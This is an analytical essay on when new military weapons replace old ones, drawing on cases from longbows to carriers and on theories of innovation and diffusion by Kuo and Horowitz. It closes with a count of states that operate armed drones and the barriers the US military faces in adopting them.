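In April 1957 Duncan Sandys, Britain's Minister of Defence, asked Parliament to approve a White Paper (a formal policy statement) that became famous for predicting the end of the crewed fighter. It said a missile defence system would "in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", as quoted by the Royal Aeronautical Society. Sandys told the Commons to read the paper as a five-year plan (Hansard, 1957). The fighter projects the government cancelled included the Avro 720 and the Saunders-Roe SR.177, according to *The H-bomber will always get through*,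 a post on the historian's blog Airminded. The English Electric P.1 survived and became the Lightning.

The government's plans were less drastic than the White Paper's wording. Hansard records a forecast, made in a debate on 9 May 1957, that fighters and surface-to-air missiles would be "complementary" for many years. By March 1958 the Royal Air Force was introducing a new version of its Javelin fighter and expecting its first Bloodhound surface-to-air missiles, according to Hansard (1958). In 1968 the air force merged Fighter Command with Bomber Command but kept the fighters, and Britain still flies crewed fighters.

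A missile battery can shoot down a bomber that comes within its range, but it cannot fly out to inspect an unidentified aircraft, escort other aircraft, or move to another part of the country in an hour, as a fighter can. Missiles did take over from heavy anti-aircraft guns, which had done the same job from the same positions. In the United States, Nike missiles replaced the guns around cities in the 1950s.

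Sandys was more accurate about bombers. In June 1957 he rejected a new supersonic bomber because it would take at least ten years to introduce. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that by then Britain and America would have efficient ballistic rockets and Soviet missile defences would probably make the bomber "exceedingly vulnerable". In 1969, Royal Navy submarines with American Polaris missiles took over Britain's main nuclear deterrent role from the V-bombers, the jets built for it. The Vulcan, one of the V-bombers, kept its other roles and attacked the airfield at Port Stanley during the Falklands War in 1982.

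The United States built the same kinds of missile but kept its nuclear bombers. Its B-52 entered service in 1955 and is still flying. American planners valued having several ways to deliver nuclear weapons, but they could also afford them. Money was probably the main reason missiles replaced bombers in this role in one country and were added alongside them in the other.

### Tanks after 1973

In the first days of the October 1973 war, Egyptian infantry armed with Soviet Sagger missiles and rocket-propelled grenades destroyed many Israeli tanks, and some commentators declared the tank obsolete. Armies had used guided anti-tank missiles since the 1950s, but never on this scale.

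The Israelis soon found ways to reduce their losses. A Sagger operator had to steer the missile with a joystick all the way to the target, which took 20 seconds or more at long range, so tank crews learned to fire at the launch point. Commanders also sent infantry and mortars forward with the tanks. Over the next decade armies bought new tanks with armour designed to defeat missile warheads. The West German Leopard 2 entered service in 1979 and the American M1 in 1980, and both armies still use improved versions.

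The missile did replace something. In the US Army it took over from the heavy recoilless rifle, which infantry had previously fired at tanks.

### Nuclear and conventional forces

The United States went to war in Korea five years after Hiroshima and fought with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons were the first to threaten all older weapons at once, since a single one can destroy an airfield, a fleet in harbour or a concentration of troops. Yet the US Navy's active fleet grew from 634 ships in June 1950 to 1,122 in June 1953.

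The Navy also added nuclear missiles without giving up carriers. It had 2 missile submarines and 24 carriers in 1958, and 41 missile submarines and 23 carriers in 1968. By 1978, carriers had fallen to 13, while missile submarines stayed at 41. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the fleet's decline after 1968 to the decision to limit American force in Vietnam and to the retirement of ships built in the Second World War.

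The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *War and Technology* argues that large wars between countries with nuclear weapons have disappeared in every region where those weapons arrived, while other wars have continued. There is no way to test whether nuclear weapons were the cause. If they were, they took over one task, deterring a major attack by another nuclear power, and left nearly all the fighting to conventional forces. They may even have increased demand for conventional forces. Gray (2001), in *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, writes that when nuclear weapons ruled out all-out war, the United States tried to escape the paralysis by inventing "limited war".

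Britain, which was trying to save money, used nuclear weapons as a reason to cut its conventional forces. The 1957 White Paper ended compulsory military service and foreshadowed large reductions in those forces. According to Hansard, a minister reported in February 1958 that the number of people serving in or supporting the British forces had fallen by about 150,000 in 1957.

### What separates the cases?

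The table sets out the answers to the four questions. The British missile case takes two rows because fighters and bombers fared differently.

| Old and new weapon | New weapon first used | New weapon became the main means | Old weapon left service | Work the old weapon kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbows and firearms, England | Before 1547 | 1580s | 1595 | Some local defence | Full replacement |
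| Sail and steam warships | 1820s, as paddle steamers | By 1886, when 34 of 38 US ships had engines | By 1899, US, except one ship | Training | Full replacement |
| Battleships and carriers | 1914, Japan | 1942–44, US | 1958, US; finally 1992 | Shelling the shore | Full replacement |
| Horses and trucks, Germany | First World War | After 1945 | After 1945 | Pack transport in mountains | Full replacement, delayed |
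| Bombers and ballistic missiles, Britain | 1944, German V-2 | 1969, for nuclear deterrence | 1980s, Vulcan bomber | Conventional bombing | Replacement in one task |
| Conventional and nuclear forces | 1945 | About 1960, for deterring nuclear powers | Still in service | Nearly all fighting | Replacement in one task |
| Fighters and surface-to-air missiles, Britain | About 1958 | Never | Still in service | Interception, escort, identification | Lasting coexistence |
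| Tanks and anti-tank missiles | 1950s | Never | Still in service | Attacking with protected firepower | Lasting coexistence |

A new weapon's ability to destroy an old one does not explain whether the old one is replaced. Armed forces still buy tanks and fighters, even though anti-tank and surface-to-air missiles can destroy them. Armies replaced horses with trucks, which were no threat to horses, and bows with muskets, which were no more dangerous to archers than to other soldiers.

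Price does not explain which older weapons survived either. Krepinevich calls the nuclear revolution comparatively cheap, and nuclear weapons left most conventional forces in place. Aircraft carriers were expensive, and they replaced battleships.

Whether an old weapon was replaced is best explained by whether the new one could do its job. Firearms shot at people from a distance, as bows did. Steamships and trucks did nearly everything that sailing ships and horses did. But anti-tank missiles could not drive across a field under fire and attack a position, as tanks could. So the weapon most at risk from a new one is usually one that does the same job, such as the recoilless rifle in the case of anti-tank missiles, while the weapon it shoots at may be quite safe. Davis's argument about horses, tanks and machine guns, described earlier, fits this pattern.

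The battleship shows the limits of the explanation. Carrier aircraft never fully replaced heavy guns for shelling a coast, and the Navy brought battleships back three times after 1945, but that job alone wasn't worth the cost of keeping them permanently. An old weapon survives only if the work left to it is worth the money, which is hard to judge in advance. In hindsight it is too easy to assume that whatever a vanished weapon still did was unimportant. The 1957 debate is some evidence that people can judge this in advance, because a speaker identified the fighter's continuing role when the missiles had barely arrived.

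Other causes mostly affected the pace. The German army kept using horses because it was short of trucks, and an arms treaty and the end of a war each sharply cut the number of battleships. The exception is Britain's choice between bombers and missiles, where money probably also decided the outcome. The table has only eight cases, chosen because they are well known, so it can suggest a rule but not establish one.

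### Krepinevich's half century and fifteen years

Krepinevich writes that the move from wooden sailing ships to all-big-gun battleships took roughly half a century, and that nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, and the doctrine and organisations to use them emerged in roughly fifteen years. He thinks the pace depends partly on how hard the major powers are competing.

His dates need checking. He says the English abandoned the longbow in the 1560s, but the Leicestershire company still had 40 archers in 1584 and the ruling against bows came in 1595. He also describes the naval battle of Preveza as a Venetian victory over the Turks, but the Ottoman fleet won it.

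The half century roughly matches his own naval dates. HMS *Dreadnought* appeared in 1906, 60 years after the French auxiliary ships of 1846 and 55 years after the *Napoléon*. But that period includes several successive replacements, as iron and then steel hulls, turbines and long-range guns each displaced something. The American counts suggest that steam alone took about 40 years from 1846 to replace sail, since by 1886 the US Navy had just one sailing warship that was not for training. Counting from the 1820s, when navies first used paddle steamers, would make it about 60.

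Fifteen years from 1945 is a fair estimate for the arrival of the main elements of the US nuclear force, but too short for the build-up. The US Navy had 7 missile submarines by 1960 and did not reach its full force of 41 until 1967, 22 years after 1945. Britain was still building its first nuclear bomber force in May 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, when the Commons heard that the first Vulcan squadrons would soon be forming.

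The two estimates also measure different things. The half-century naval transition ended with the sailing warship gone, whereas conventional forces were still fighting at the end of the fifteen-year nuclear one. Comparing the two durations therefore doesn't show whether old weapons now disappear faster. The nuclear estimate counts only the arrival of the new weapon, and on that measure the carrier took about 30 years, from 1914 to 1942–44. It took 78 years if we count until the last battleship retired.

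There is reason to expect new weapons to arrive faster than they once did. Roland (2009) points out in *War and Technology* that before the middle of the twentieth century, officers expected to retire with the same weapons they had trained on. Since then, governments have paid for continuous military research, and officers expect their weapons to keep changing. This affects how quickly new weapons enter service more than how quickly old ones leave it, as the B-52's long career shows.

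### Has a new weapon ever made an old one obsolete?

Fabian claims in his Modern War Institute article that no invention from gunpowder to cyber capabilities made earlier forms of military power obsolete. The claim is weakest for gunpowder. According to FPRI's essay, firearms "did away with the bow altogether", and that is what happened in England, apart from a few local militias.

Fabian could reply that infantry who shoot from a distance survived and only their equipment changed. His claim is about "forms of military power", and on that reading most of his examples hold up. Bombers did not remove the need for armies, and surface fleets outlived the battleship. But a government deciding whether to order more tanks needs to know whether tanks will remain useful, and it can't infer that from the survival of ground combat in general.

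Fortresses show the difference between the two readings because they survived gunpowder as a form of defence, while the high-walled castle did not. Fabian cites them as an example of defenders adapting to gunpowder, and Krepinevich agrees that defenders adapted. In the 1420s cannon began to force besieged cities to surrender. In the sixteenth century engineers responded with fortresses that had low, thick walls and projecting bastions and could hold out for months or years.

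A dominant weapon can also disappear without a clear successor. According to Roland, chariots dominated warfare in the eastern Mediterranean from the eighteenth century BCE. The Egyptians and Hittites brought an estimated 5,000 to the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, but within a century chariots were no longer the main weapon. Historians have suggested iron weapons, new infantry tactics and the ruinous cost of horses as explanations, but Roland calls the cause a mystery. Chariots may be an exception to the rule that weapons disappear when something else does their work better, or the evidence of what replaced them may be lost.

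### Weapons that failed to spread

Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, and by definition his list contains only new weapons and methods that succeeded. Naval records also include new weapons that did not succeed, such as rigid airships. The US Navy operated one or two of them every year from 1924 to 1934 and none from 1935 on.

Supporters of the torpedo boat, which was small and cheap, expected it to make battleships too vulnerable to be worth building. The US Navy had 12 torpedo boats and 6 battleships in 1898, and 33 torpedo boats and 25 battleships in 1908. After 1916 the official count no longer lists torpedo boats as a separate type. In April 1917 the Navy had 37 battleships and 66 destroyers. Navies first built destroyers to hunt torpedo boats, but destroyers soon carried torpedoes too. The torpedo outlasted the torpedo boat and was used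 on destroyers, submarines and aircraft.

Leaving out failed weapons makes replacement look more common than it is. Suppose 20 new weapons appear, of which 5 replace an older weapon, 5 are used alongside one and 10 are abandoned. Historians who write only about the 10 survivors will find that half of them replaced something. A planner doesn't know in a weapon's first few years whether it will survive, so the right starting estimate of its chance of replacing an older one is 5 in 20, or a quarter.

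Fame can also bias a list the other way, because people have less reason to retell predictions that came true. The 1957 White Paper and the 1973 claims that the tank was obsolete are remembered because the predictions failed. Sandys's forecast about British bombers, which largely came true, is retold less often. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the proportions in the table above are a poor guide to the odds for the next weapon.

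Average replacement times are biased downward because they include only completed replacements, which leaves out the slowest ones. For example, surface-to-air missiles have competed with crewed fighters since the 1950s, but the averages exclude this case because the fighters are still in service.

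## What has it cost to replace weapons too early or too late?

Between February 1941 and June 1942 the British army lost most of its battles against German forces in North Africa, although it usually began them with more infantry, tanks and guns. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist now at George Mason University, blames the army's peacetime choice to rely on tanks fighting almost alone and let its older skill at combining infantry and artillery decay.

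### Kuo's theory

Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation is most likely to harm a force whose commitments already exceed its resources. Kuo defines innovation as creating a new way of fighting, which changes a service's equipment and organisation, and its doctrine (the agreed method of using them). Kuo (2021) gives the reasoning in more detail in a conference draft, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*.

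A service can replace weapons too early when its missions grow while its money and manpower shrink, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". Giving up commitments and spending more are both unpopular, and a new way of fighting seems to close the gap without either. Officers who fear for their service's future then become receptive to radical proposals, read thin evidence generously and move ahead without fully answering critics. The service pays for the new capability by cutting proven ones before anyone has shown that the new one works. When war comes, the new capability can't do the job alone, the enemy attacks the weaknesses that the cuts created, and combat units go back to the older methods.

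Kuo uses the term "undermatch" for cases where a service's missions grow or its resources shrink, but not both. He thinks a service in that position is under less pressure to gamble and has time to test, but he doesn't claim that its innovations will succeed.

### British and German tanks

After the First World War the British army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in about two years, while the empire it guarded grew from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter. The army's budget fell by 25% between 1922 and 1925. Two officers, J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, proposed to solve the problem with fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks. Fuller claimed that one such division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a major war.

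The army tried the idea in exercises, with poor results. In 1927 its experimental mechanised force failed to take a hill because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks and guns added, fought the experimental force to a stalemate. In 1934 a larger mobile force lost to a division without mechanised units. Tank officers blamed the commander, and Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, since the flags representing them cost far less than real guns. Their complaints were partly justified, because the director of the 1928 exercises had set out to expose the tanks' limits. But the army went ahead without a trial that answered the critics. Its last pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four later became standard.

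In the desert, German units placed anti-tank guns well forward and lured British tanks toward them. The British tanks charged with little artillery fire to suppress the guns, and two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded that winter with heavy tank losses, but the Germans took the port in June 1942. Relying on tanks also weakened the infantry. Infantry commanders expected tanks to protect them, so the army scattered its tanks among infantry units.

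The army recovered by returning to the methods of 1918. From July 1942 its artillery again concentrated its fire, and its infantry received more anti-tank guns and learned to defend itself. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein that October, General Montgomery spent almost two months rehearsing attacks in which infantry, guns and tanks worked together. He won the battle with 13,110 casualties, close to the 13,000 he had expected.

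On Kuo's reading, the German army faced an undermatch. The Versailles treaty limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks, but the army expected to rearm. It considered and dropped two radical schemes: a small, mobile professional army, and a guerrilla defence, which failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. It then added tanks to its existing infantry and artillery methods.

### Strategic bombing and Korea

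Kuo's doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, extends the theory to the US Navy and US Air Force. Between 1945 and 1950, both developed strategic air warfare, meaning long-range attacks on an enemy's homeland. They then had to fight a different kind of war in Korea.

The Air Force fits the theory better. It gave priority to nuclear bombers, and in 1948 it reduced Tactical Air Command, which supported armies on the ground, to little more than a planning staff. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, American jets based in Japan had fuel for only a short time over the battlefield. The Air Force put some of their pilots back into propeller-driven Mustangs from the Second World War, which could stay longer and use rough airstrips. Its bombers ran out of major industrial targets within a few months. In December 1950 the Air Force restored Tactical Air Command to its former standing.

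The Navy also wanted a nuclear role, but the defence secretary cancelled its planned giant carrier in April 1949. The Navy went to war with older carriers, whose propeller aircraft were well suited to attacking troops. Its forces were better balanced partly because a civilian had overruled it, so it is a weak example of a service that innovated more wisely.

The Air Force did not do as badly in Korea as British tanks did in the desert. The Mitchell Institute (2022), which promotes airpower, quotes the American ground commander, General Walton Walker, as saying that without the Fifth Air Force's support "we would not have been able to stay in Korea". Walker was an Army officer with no obvious reason to flatter another service. Because of the cuts, the Air Force probably had to improvise for some months, and the troops under attack in those months probably suffered more than the Air Force did.

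### The pentomic division

Kuo's last comparison is between two designs for a US Army division. In the 1950s President Eisenhower cut the Army's budget and relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union. The Army responded with the pentomic division, which it began introducing in 1956. This design replaced the traditional three regiments with five battle groups, spread out so that one nuclear strike could not destroy them all. The new infantry division had a few thousand fewer men than the old one and no longer used regiments and battalions as levels of command.

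Commanders found it hard to direct five battle groups at once and doubted that the division could hold out in a long conventional fight. From 1962 the Army replaced that division with the Reorganization Objective Army Division (ROAD), which had three brigade headquarters and brought back battalions. Commanders could give each brigade more or fewer battalions as the task required.

No pentomic division ever fought a war, so judgements of the harm come from exercises and staff studies. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because President Kennedy raised the Army's budget and asked for stronger conventional forces in the same years.

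### How far the cases support the theory

The evidence consists of just three comparisons, and only the British one ends in clear defeats. The other two come from the United States in the first twenty years of the nuclear age. Kuo acknowledges these limits, calling the armour comparison a test of the theory's plausibility and saying that fuller testing is still to come. According to George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), he was still finishing a book on the subject.

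He chose Britain because earlier scholars had treated its army as one that failed to innovate, so a finding of harmful innovation there would be surprising. This is a good way to show that such harm can happen, but it does not show how often, because he picked a case with a bad outcome and did not count the innovations that went well.

Kuo also leaves out the British victory over Italy in the winter of 1940–41, partly because, he writes, the 7th Armoured Division took part only in minor skirmishes. This understates the role of the division, which cut across the desert in February 1941 and trapped the retreating Italian army at Beda Fomm, ending the campaign. The blocking force there combined armoured cars, infantry and guns, so the episode still supports his view of how tanks should fight.

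The label "wicked mismatch" is also hard to apply. Germany's army had 100,000 men and no tanks, faced France and Poland, and hoped to overturn the peace settlement, so it looks at least as overstretched as the British army. Kuo classes Germany as an undermatch because its officers and politicians shared the same goals and expected rearmament. If the classification depends on expectations, a historian who knows the outcome can easily choose the label that fits.

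The hardest question is whether the innovation or the shortage of money did the damage. Suppose a force has a fighting strength of 100, and budget cuts would reduce this to 60 if it kept its old methods. It gambles on a new weapon instead and ends up with 45. The cuts account for 40 points of the loss and the gamble for 15, but someone who only compared the force before and after would see a loss of 55 and might blame the gamble for all of it.

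Kuo answers that the Germans had even less experience with tanks and still did better, and that by August 1939 Britain was building more tanks a month than Germany. This is a reasonable reply about equipment, but by his own account lack of money also spoiled the British tests, since a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the yearly budget for tank experiments. A richer army might have tried the same radical idea and found out sooner that it was wrong.

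The causes are hard to separate in the recovery too, because at Second Alamein the British had about twice as many men and tanks as their opponents, some of their tanks were new American Shermans, and the Germans and Italians were short of fuel. Kuo's better evidence is how the battles went and what commanders on both sides wrote. Rommel and several British generals all cited tanks fighting without infantry and guns as a cause of the British defeats. The defeated generals had an interest in blaming the doctrine they inherited, but Rommel didn't.

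Two American cases outside Kuo's sample suggest that shortage and harmful innovation don't always go together. In the 1950s, when money for air weapons was fairly plentiful, the US Navy ordered the Phantom fighter without a gun because it expected missiles to replace guns. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* cites the Sparrow missile's problems in Vietnam as an example of technology falling short of expectations in combat. The Air Force later bought Phantoms with a built-in cannon. The Navy never did, and it improved its results largely by teaching pilots to dogfight again, which suggests that the loss of dogfighting skill had mattered at least as much as the lack of a gun.

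After Vietnam, by contrast, American defence budgets fell while Soviet forces grew, which comes close to Kuo's definition of a wicked mismatch. The Pentagon bet on guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, writes in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that the Gulf Wars showed how effective these were. Unlike Britain in its gamble, the United States also bought new tanks, artillery and fighters, which it could afford once budgets rose again around 1980.

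There is therefore good evidence that cutting proven methods in favor of an untested one hurt the British in the desert, but much weaker evidence that a mismatch between missions and money causes such mistakes.

### Keeping the old weapon too long

For decades the British defeats were a standard example of the opposite mistake, changing too late. In his own account, Liddell Hart blamed conservative generals for ignoring early advocates of the tank, and historians did not overturn this view until the 1980s. Tuck (2023), a lecturer in strategic studies at King's College London, warns that people explain unexpected results by saying the loser had an outdated model of war. Lists of armies that changed too late probably include others whose defeats were wrongly explained this way.

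Austria in 1866 is a clearer, though not pure, example. Prussia had adopted the needle gun, a rifle loaded from the rear, in 1841. Soldiers could load it lying down and fire about five shots a minute. Austrian infantry used a muzzle-loader that was accurate at longer range but fired perhaps two shots a minute and was awkward to load except standing. Austrian troops fought alongside the Prussians against Denmark in 1864 and could see the needle gun in use, but their army kept its muzzle-loaders. At Königgrätz two years later, Austria lost about 44,000 men, around half of them prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. The following year, Austria began converting its rifles to load from the rear.

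Austrian tactics made the losses worse. After the French beat them with bayonet charges in 1859, the Austrians trained to charge in dense columns, which worked badly against a fast-firing rifle. The army had changed its tactics too hastily and was too slow to adopt a new rifle. A shortage of money helped keep the old weapon in service, whereas Kuo's theory links shortage to discarding old weapons.

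Armenia's defeat by Azerbaijan in 2020 may be the best recent example of the cost of replacing weapons too late. *A Failure to Innovate*, a 2022 article from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, identifies the root cause as flawed doctrine inherited from the Soviet Union. Armenia had some warning, because Azerbaijan had used Israeli one-way attack drones against its forces in 2016. But Armenia had won the previous full-scale war, in 1994, with Soviet weapons and methods, so it had little reason to change. Azerbaijan also spent more than twice as much on its military, so better doctrine might have reduced Armenia's losses without changing the outcome.

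The same years can count as both kinds of error. RAND's *Innovation in the United States Air Force* lists close air support (air attacks on enemy troops near one's own) from 1946 to 1951 as an apparent failure to innovate. Kuo sees this kind of neglect as a result of innovating elsewhere. Both descriptions are fair, because a service that puts its money into bombers is early with one task and late with another. This helps explain why the political scientist Stephen Rosen, whom Kuo quotes, found only failures to innovate when he searched American military history for clear cases of bad innovation.

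The damage from replacing weapons too late depends on how long the force has to catch up. The Signal (2025) summarises the view of Matthew Tattar, of the US Naval War College, that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. This holds only for a force that survives long enough to do so. Austria lost its decisive battle within three weeks of the war's start, and Armenia's war lasted 44 days. The British, with Egypt behind them and factories out of German reach, had well over a year to correct the opposite mistake of replacing weapons too early.

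### When each error is likelier

A planner can compare the two risks with a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the new weapon will do the old one's job in war. Let E be the loss if the force discards the old weapon and the new one fails, and L the loss if it relies on the old weapon when the new one would have worked. Discarding the old weapon is the better bet when pL is greater than (1−p)E, which means when

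p > E/(E+L)

If the loss from replacing a weapon too early (E) is 9 and the loss from replacing it too late (L) is 3, the planner should be more than 75% sure that the new weapon can replace the old one before giving up the old one. If the enemy already has the new weapon in quantity and L rises to 27, 25% is enough. Keeping both weapons avoids either loss but costs money. If E is 9, L is 3 and the probability that the new weapon can replace the old one (p) is one half, relying on the old weapon alone has an expected loss of 1.5, so keeping both makes sense only if it costs less than that.

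Replacing too early is the greater danger when the evidence for the new weapon comes from exercises that its supporters interpret, and when the force has to cut something else to pay for it. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), Lin says that because nobody yet has a new technology, "you can paint a picture of it that glosses over difficulties". The old weapon's faults are already well known. The risk grows if the old weapon does several jobs and the new one has proved effective at only one, if the lost skill would take years to rebuild, or if planners prepare for only one kind of war. Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald, in War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, worried that an American turn towards high technology would let a decade's experience of fighting insurgents wither.

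Armies are more likely to wait too long when the new weapon has already worked in somebody else's war and does the same job as the old one, as the needle gun did. They are also more likely to wait too long after a recent victory, or when they can't afford the replacement. A country that expects a short war on its own border has the most to lose by waiting, because it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

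## Why do some armed forces adopt new weapons sooner than others?

Austria was short of money for new rifles before 1866, but rich forces can also be slow to adopt weapons. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers adoption-capacity theory to explain both cases. He argues that a state needs enough money to buy or build a new weapon, and armed forces able to change their recruiting, training and operations to use it.

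Weapons differ in how much money and reorganisation they require. According to E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion*, Horowitz rates aircraft carriers very high on both. Nuclear weapons need enormous sums but fairly little reorganisation. Suicide terrorism costs almost nothing, but few groups can reorganise to do it. Battleship fleets fall in the middle on both. Horowitz's theory predicts that the more money and reorganisation a weapon requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it.

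Battleships were easier to adopt than carriers, and they spread faster. A navy could put a new battleship into a squadron it already had, whereas a carrier needed pilots, deck crews, aircraft mechanics and admirals who understood flying. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and by the end of 1914 about ten other navies had battleships of the same type. Brazil and Argentina ordered theirs from foreign shipyards. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but by the end of 1941 only Britain, Japan and the United States had carrier fleets. France had one slow carrier.

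The comparison is not entirely fair to the carrier, because arms treaties and the Depression held back all naval building between the wars. It is also difficult to measure how hard carriers were to organise, because anyone rating them already knows how few navies managed it. In a debate published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics raise a similar objection to Horowitz's work on terrorism, which used a group's age to measure how rigid it was. They think its size is a better guide.

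A state may also be right not to adopt a weapon. In his dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, Horowitz lists countering the weapon, finding allies and moving towards neutrality as other possible responses.

### Can rivals copy the weapon?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex for rivals to copy quickly, even with stolen designs. When Imperial Germany started building its own dreadnoughts in 1907, its civilian steel and engineering firms already had many of the necessary skills. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged it inferior. Much of what China lacked was experience, which engineers gain by building earlier aircraft and cannot get through espionage.

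Krepinevich takes nearly the opposite view. According to Overy's (2024) summary of Krepinevich's book in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, rivals soon copy an important innovation, and China and Russia have nearly caught up with the United States in precision weapons. But Overy notes that Russia's drones and hypersonic missiles did not stop its war in Ukraine from becoming a slogging match of infantry, artillery and tanks. The two views are easier to reconcile if Krepinevich is mostly describing who has a type of weapon and the Gillis are describing how good it is.

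### Invention and spread within a force

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe criticise theories of military innovation for concentrating on single weapons such as the aircraft carrier. They study general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. Electricity, for example, gave navies radio, searchlights and powered gun turrets, and also changed the factories that built the ships. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the military effects of such technologies are broad, arrive late, and favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They expect AI to follow the same course.

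If they are right, the date of first use is a poor guide to who benefits. Suppose one army invents useful targeting software, and ten years later 5% of its units use it. Another army copies the software three years after the invention, and 60% of its units use it by year ten. The second army probably gains more. Ding calls overlooking this the "innovation fallacy" (cited in Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*).

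### The spread of armed drones

Large armed drones are a useful test because researchers have for years counted the states that own them. The count usually covers MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones, which are reusable, remotely flown aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. It excludes FPV and one-way attack drones.

The most regular counts come from Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that opposes the spread of armed drones. Its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 states as of November 2026, and its post *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* gives totals for the start of 2021 and the end of 2023. Three earlier updates, *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), *Armed drone proliferation update* (Cole, 2023) and *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), fill the gaps. For the years before 2021, *These countries have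 armed drones* (Fortune, 2016) and *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) each give one figure. The definitions in these two sources may not match Drone Wars UK's exactly.

| Date | States with armed drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | At least 10 | Fortune |
| 2019 | 18 | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
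| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Cole |
| End of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

Nearly eight states a year joined the list from 2021 to 2023, and fewer than four a year have joined since. Drone Wars UK suggests that Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the TB2, may not be able to build and maintain many more. Most of the keenest buyers may also already have their drones, or some states may be buying one-way attack drones instead, which the list leaves out.

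The pattern fits Horowitz's theory best, mainly because the jump in adoption came when a cheaper supplier entered the market. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million each. Canada's contract for eleven American SkyGuardians, with ground stations and initial weapons, cost $1.8 billion, or about $164 million each. The packages differ, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap. Drone Wars UK reports that 24 states have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, while the total number of states with armed drones grew by 34.

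Sellers also supply some of the organisation needed to use new weapons. Azerbaijan ordered TB2 drones in June 2020 and used them in combat that autumn. Drone Wars UK thinks Turkish contractors may have flown them, because the drones entered combat so soon after the order. Contractors probably operate the drones in eastern Libya too. In Horowitz's theory, a state either has the capacity to reorganise or lacks it, but these states seem to have hired contractors to provide it.

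The number of countries that own drones overstates how many can operate them on their own, because some rely on hired crews and others leave their aircraft idle. In 2022 it was unclear whether four of the 26 owners had working drones. Iraq received at least four Chinese drones in 2015, and a US military report in 2019 suggested that only one could still fly. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige.

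The Gillis wrote in 2016 that drone warfare would be hard to spread, because even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt the aircraft. They were too pessimistic about ownership but more accurate about manufacturing. India gave up its own armed drone in January 2024 after more than a decade of work, and Indonesia cancelled its own in 2022 after at least seven years. Taiwan's has crashed at least twice in testing. All three have since ordered or received foreign drones, though those for Taiwan are apparently unarmed. Still, middle-sized powers can build drones, as Turkey and Iran have done.

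Neither theory explains why Nigeria had armed drones by 2015 and Germany agreed to buy them only in 2022. Germany had more money and a more capable military, but it also had a long public debate about the ethics of drone strikes. Nigeria bought from China, which was willing to sell. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) covers 1994 to 2019 and finds that security threats were not the only cause of the spread. After 2011, non-democracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones, which the paper links to China's entry into the export market. American sales, by contrast, have slowed. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 247 American drones in Africa, only 29 of them from after 2020, and attributes the slowdown to tighter export controls and political constraints.

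Cheaper drones have spread further still. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had made at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91. One attack is a low bar for adoption, but the faster growth among non-state groups is what Horowitz's theory would predict when the price falls to a few hundred dollars.

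Ding and Dafoe's argument needs a different test because the list gives the Maldives, with three TB2s, the same weight as the United States, and doesn't show how many units in any force can use a drone. Exports by volume look different again. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms sales, in which the United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports.

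### Eight barriers inside the US military

The US military has more money than any other and long experience of flying drones, so on Horowitz's theory it should adopt them early. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, studied ten Air Force and Navy programmes and found that the services adopted mostly simple drones and left the most capable ones out of their inventories. They adopted a drone when its funding was steady and it solved a military problem they could not otherwise solve.

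Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, examines what slows the American military's adoption of new weapons today, using autonomous drones as his case. He sorts the obstacles into eight kinds and judges how each would change in a total war with an equal opponent such as China.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computing power that the best software needs | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
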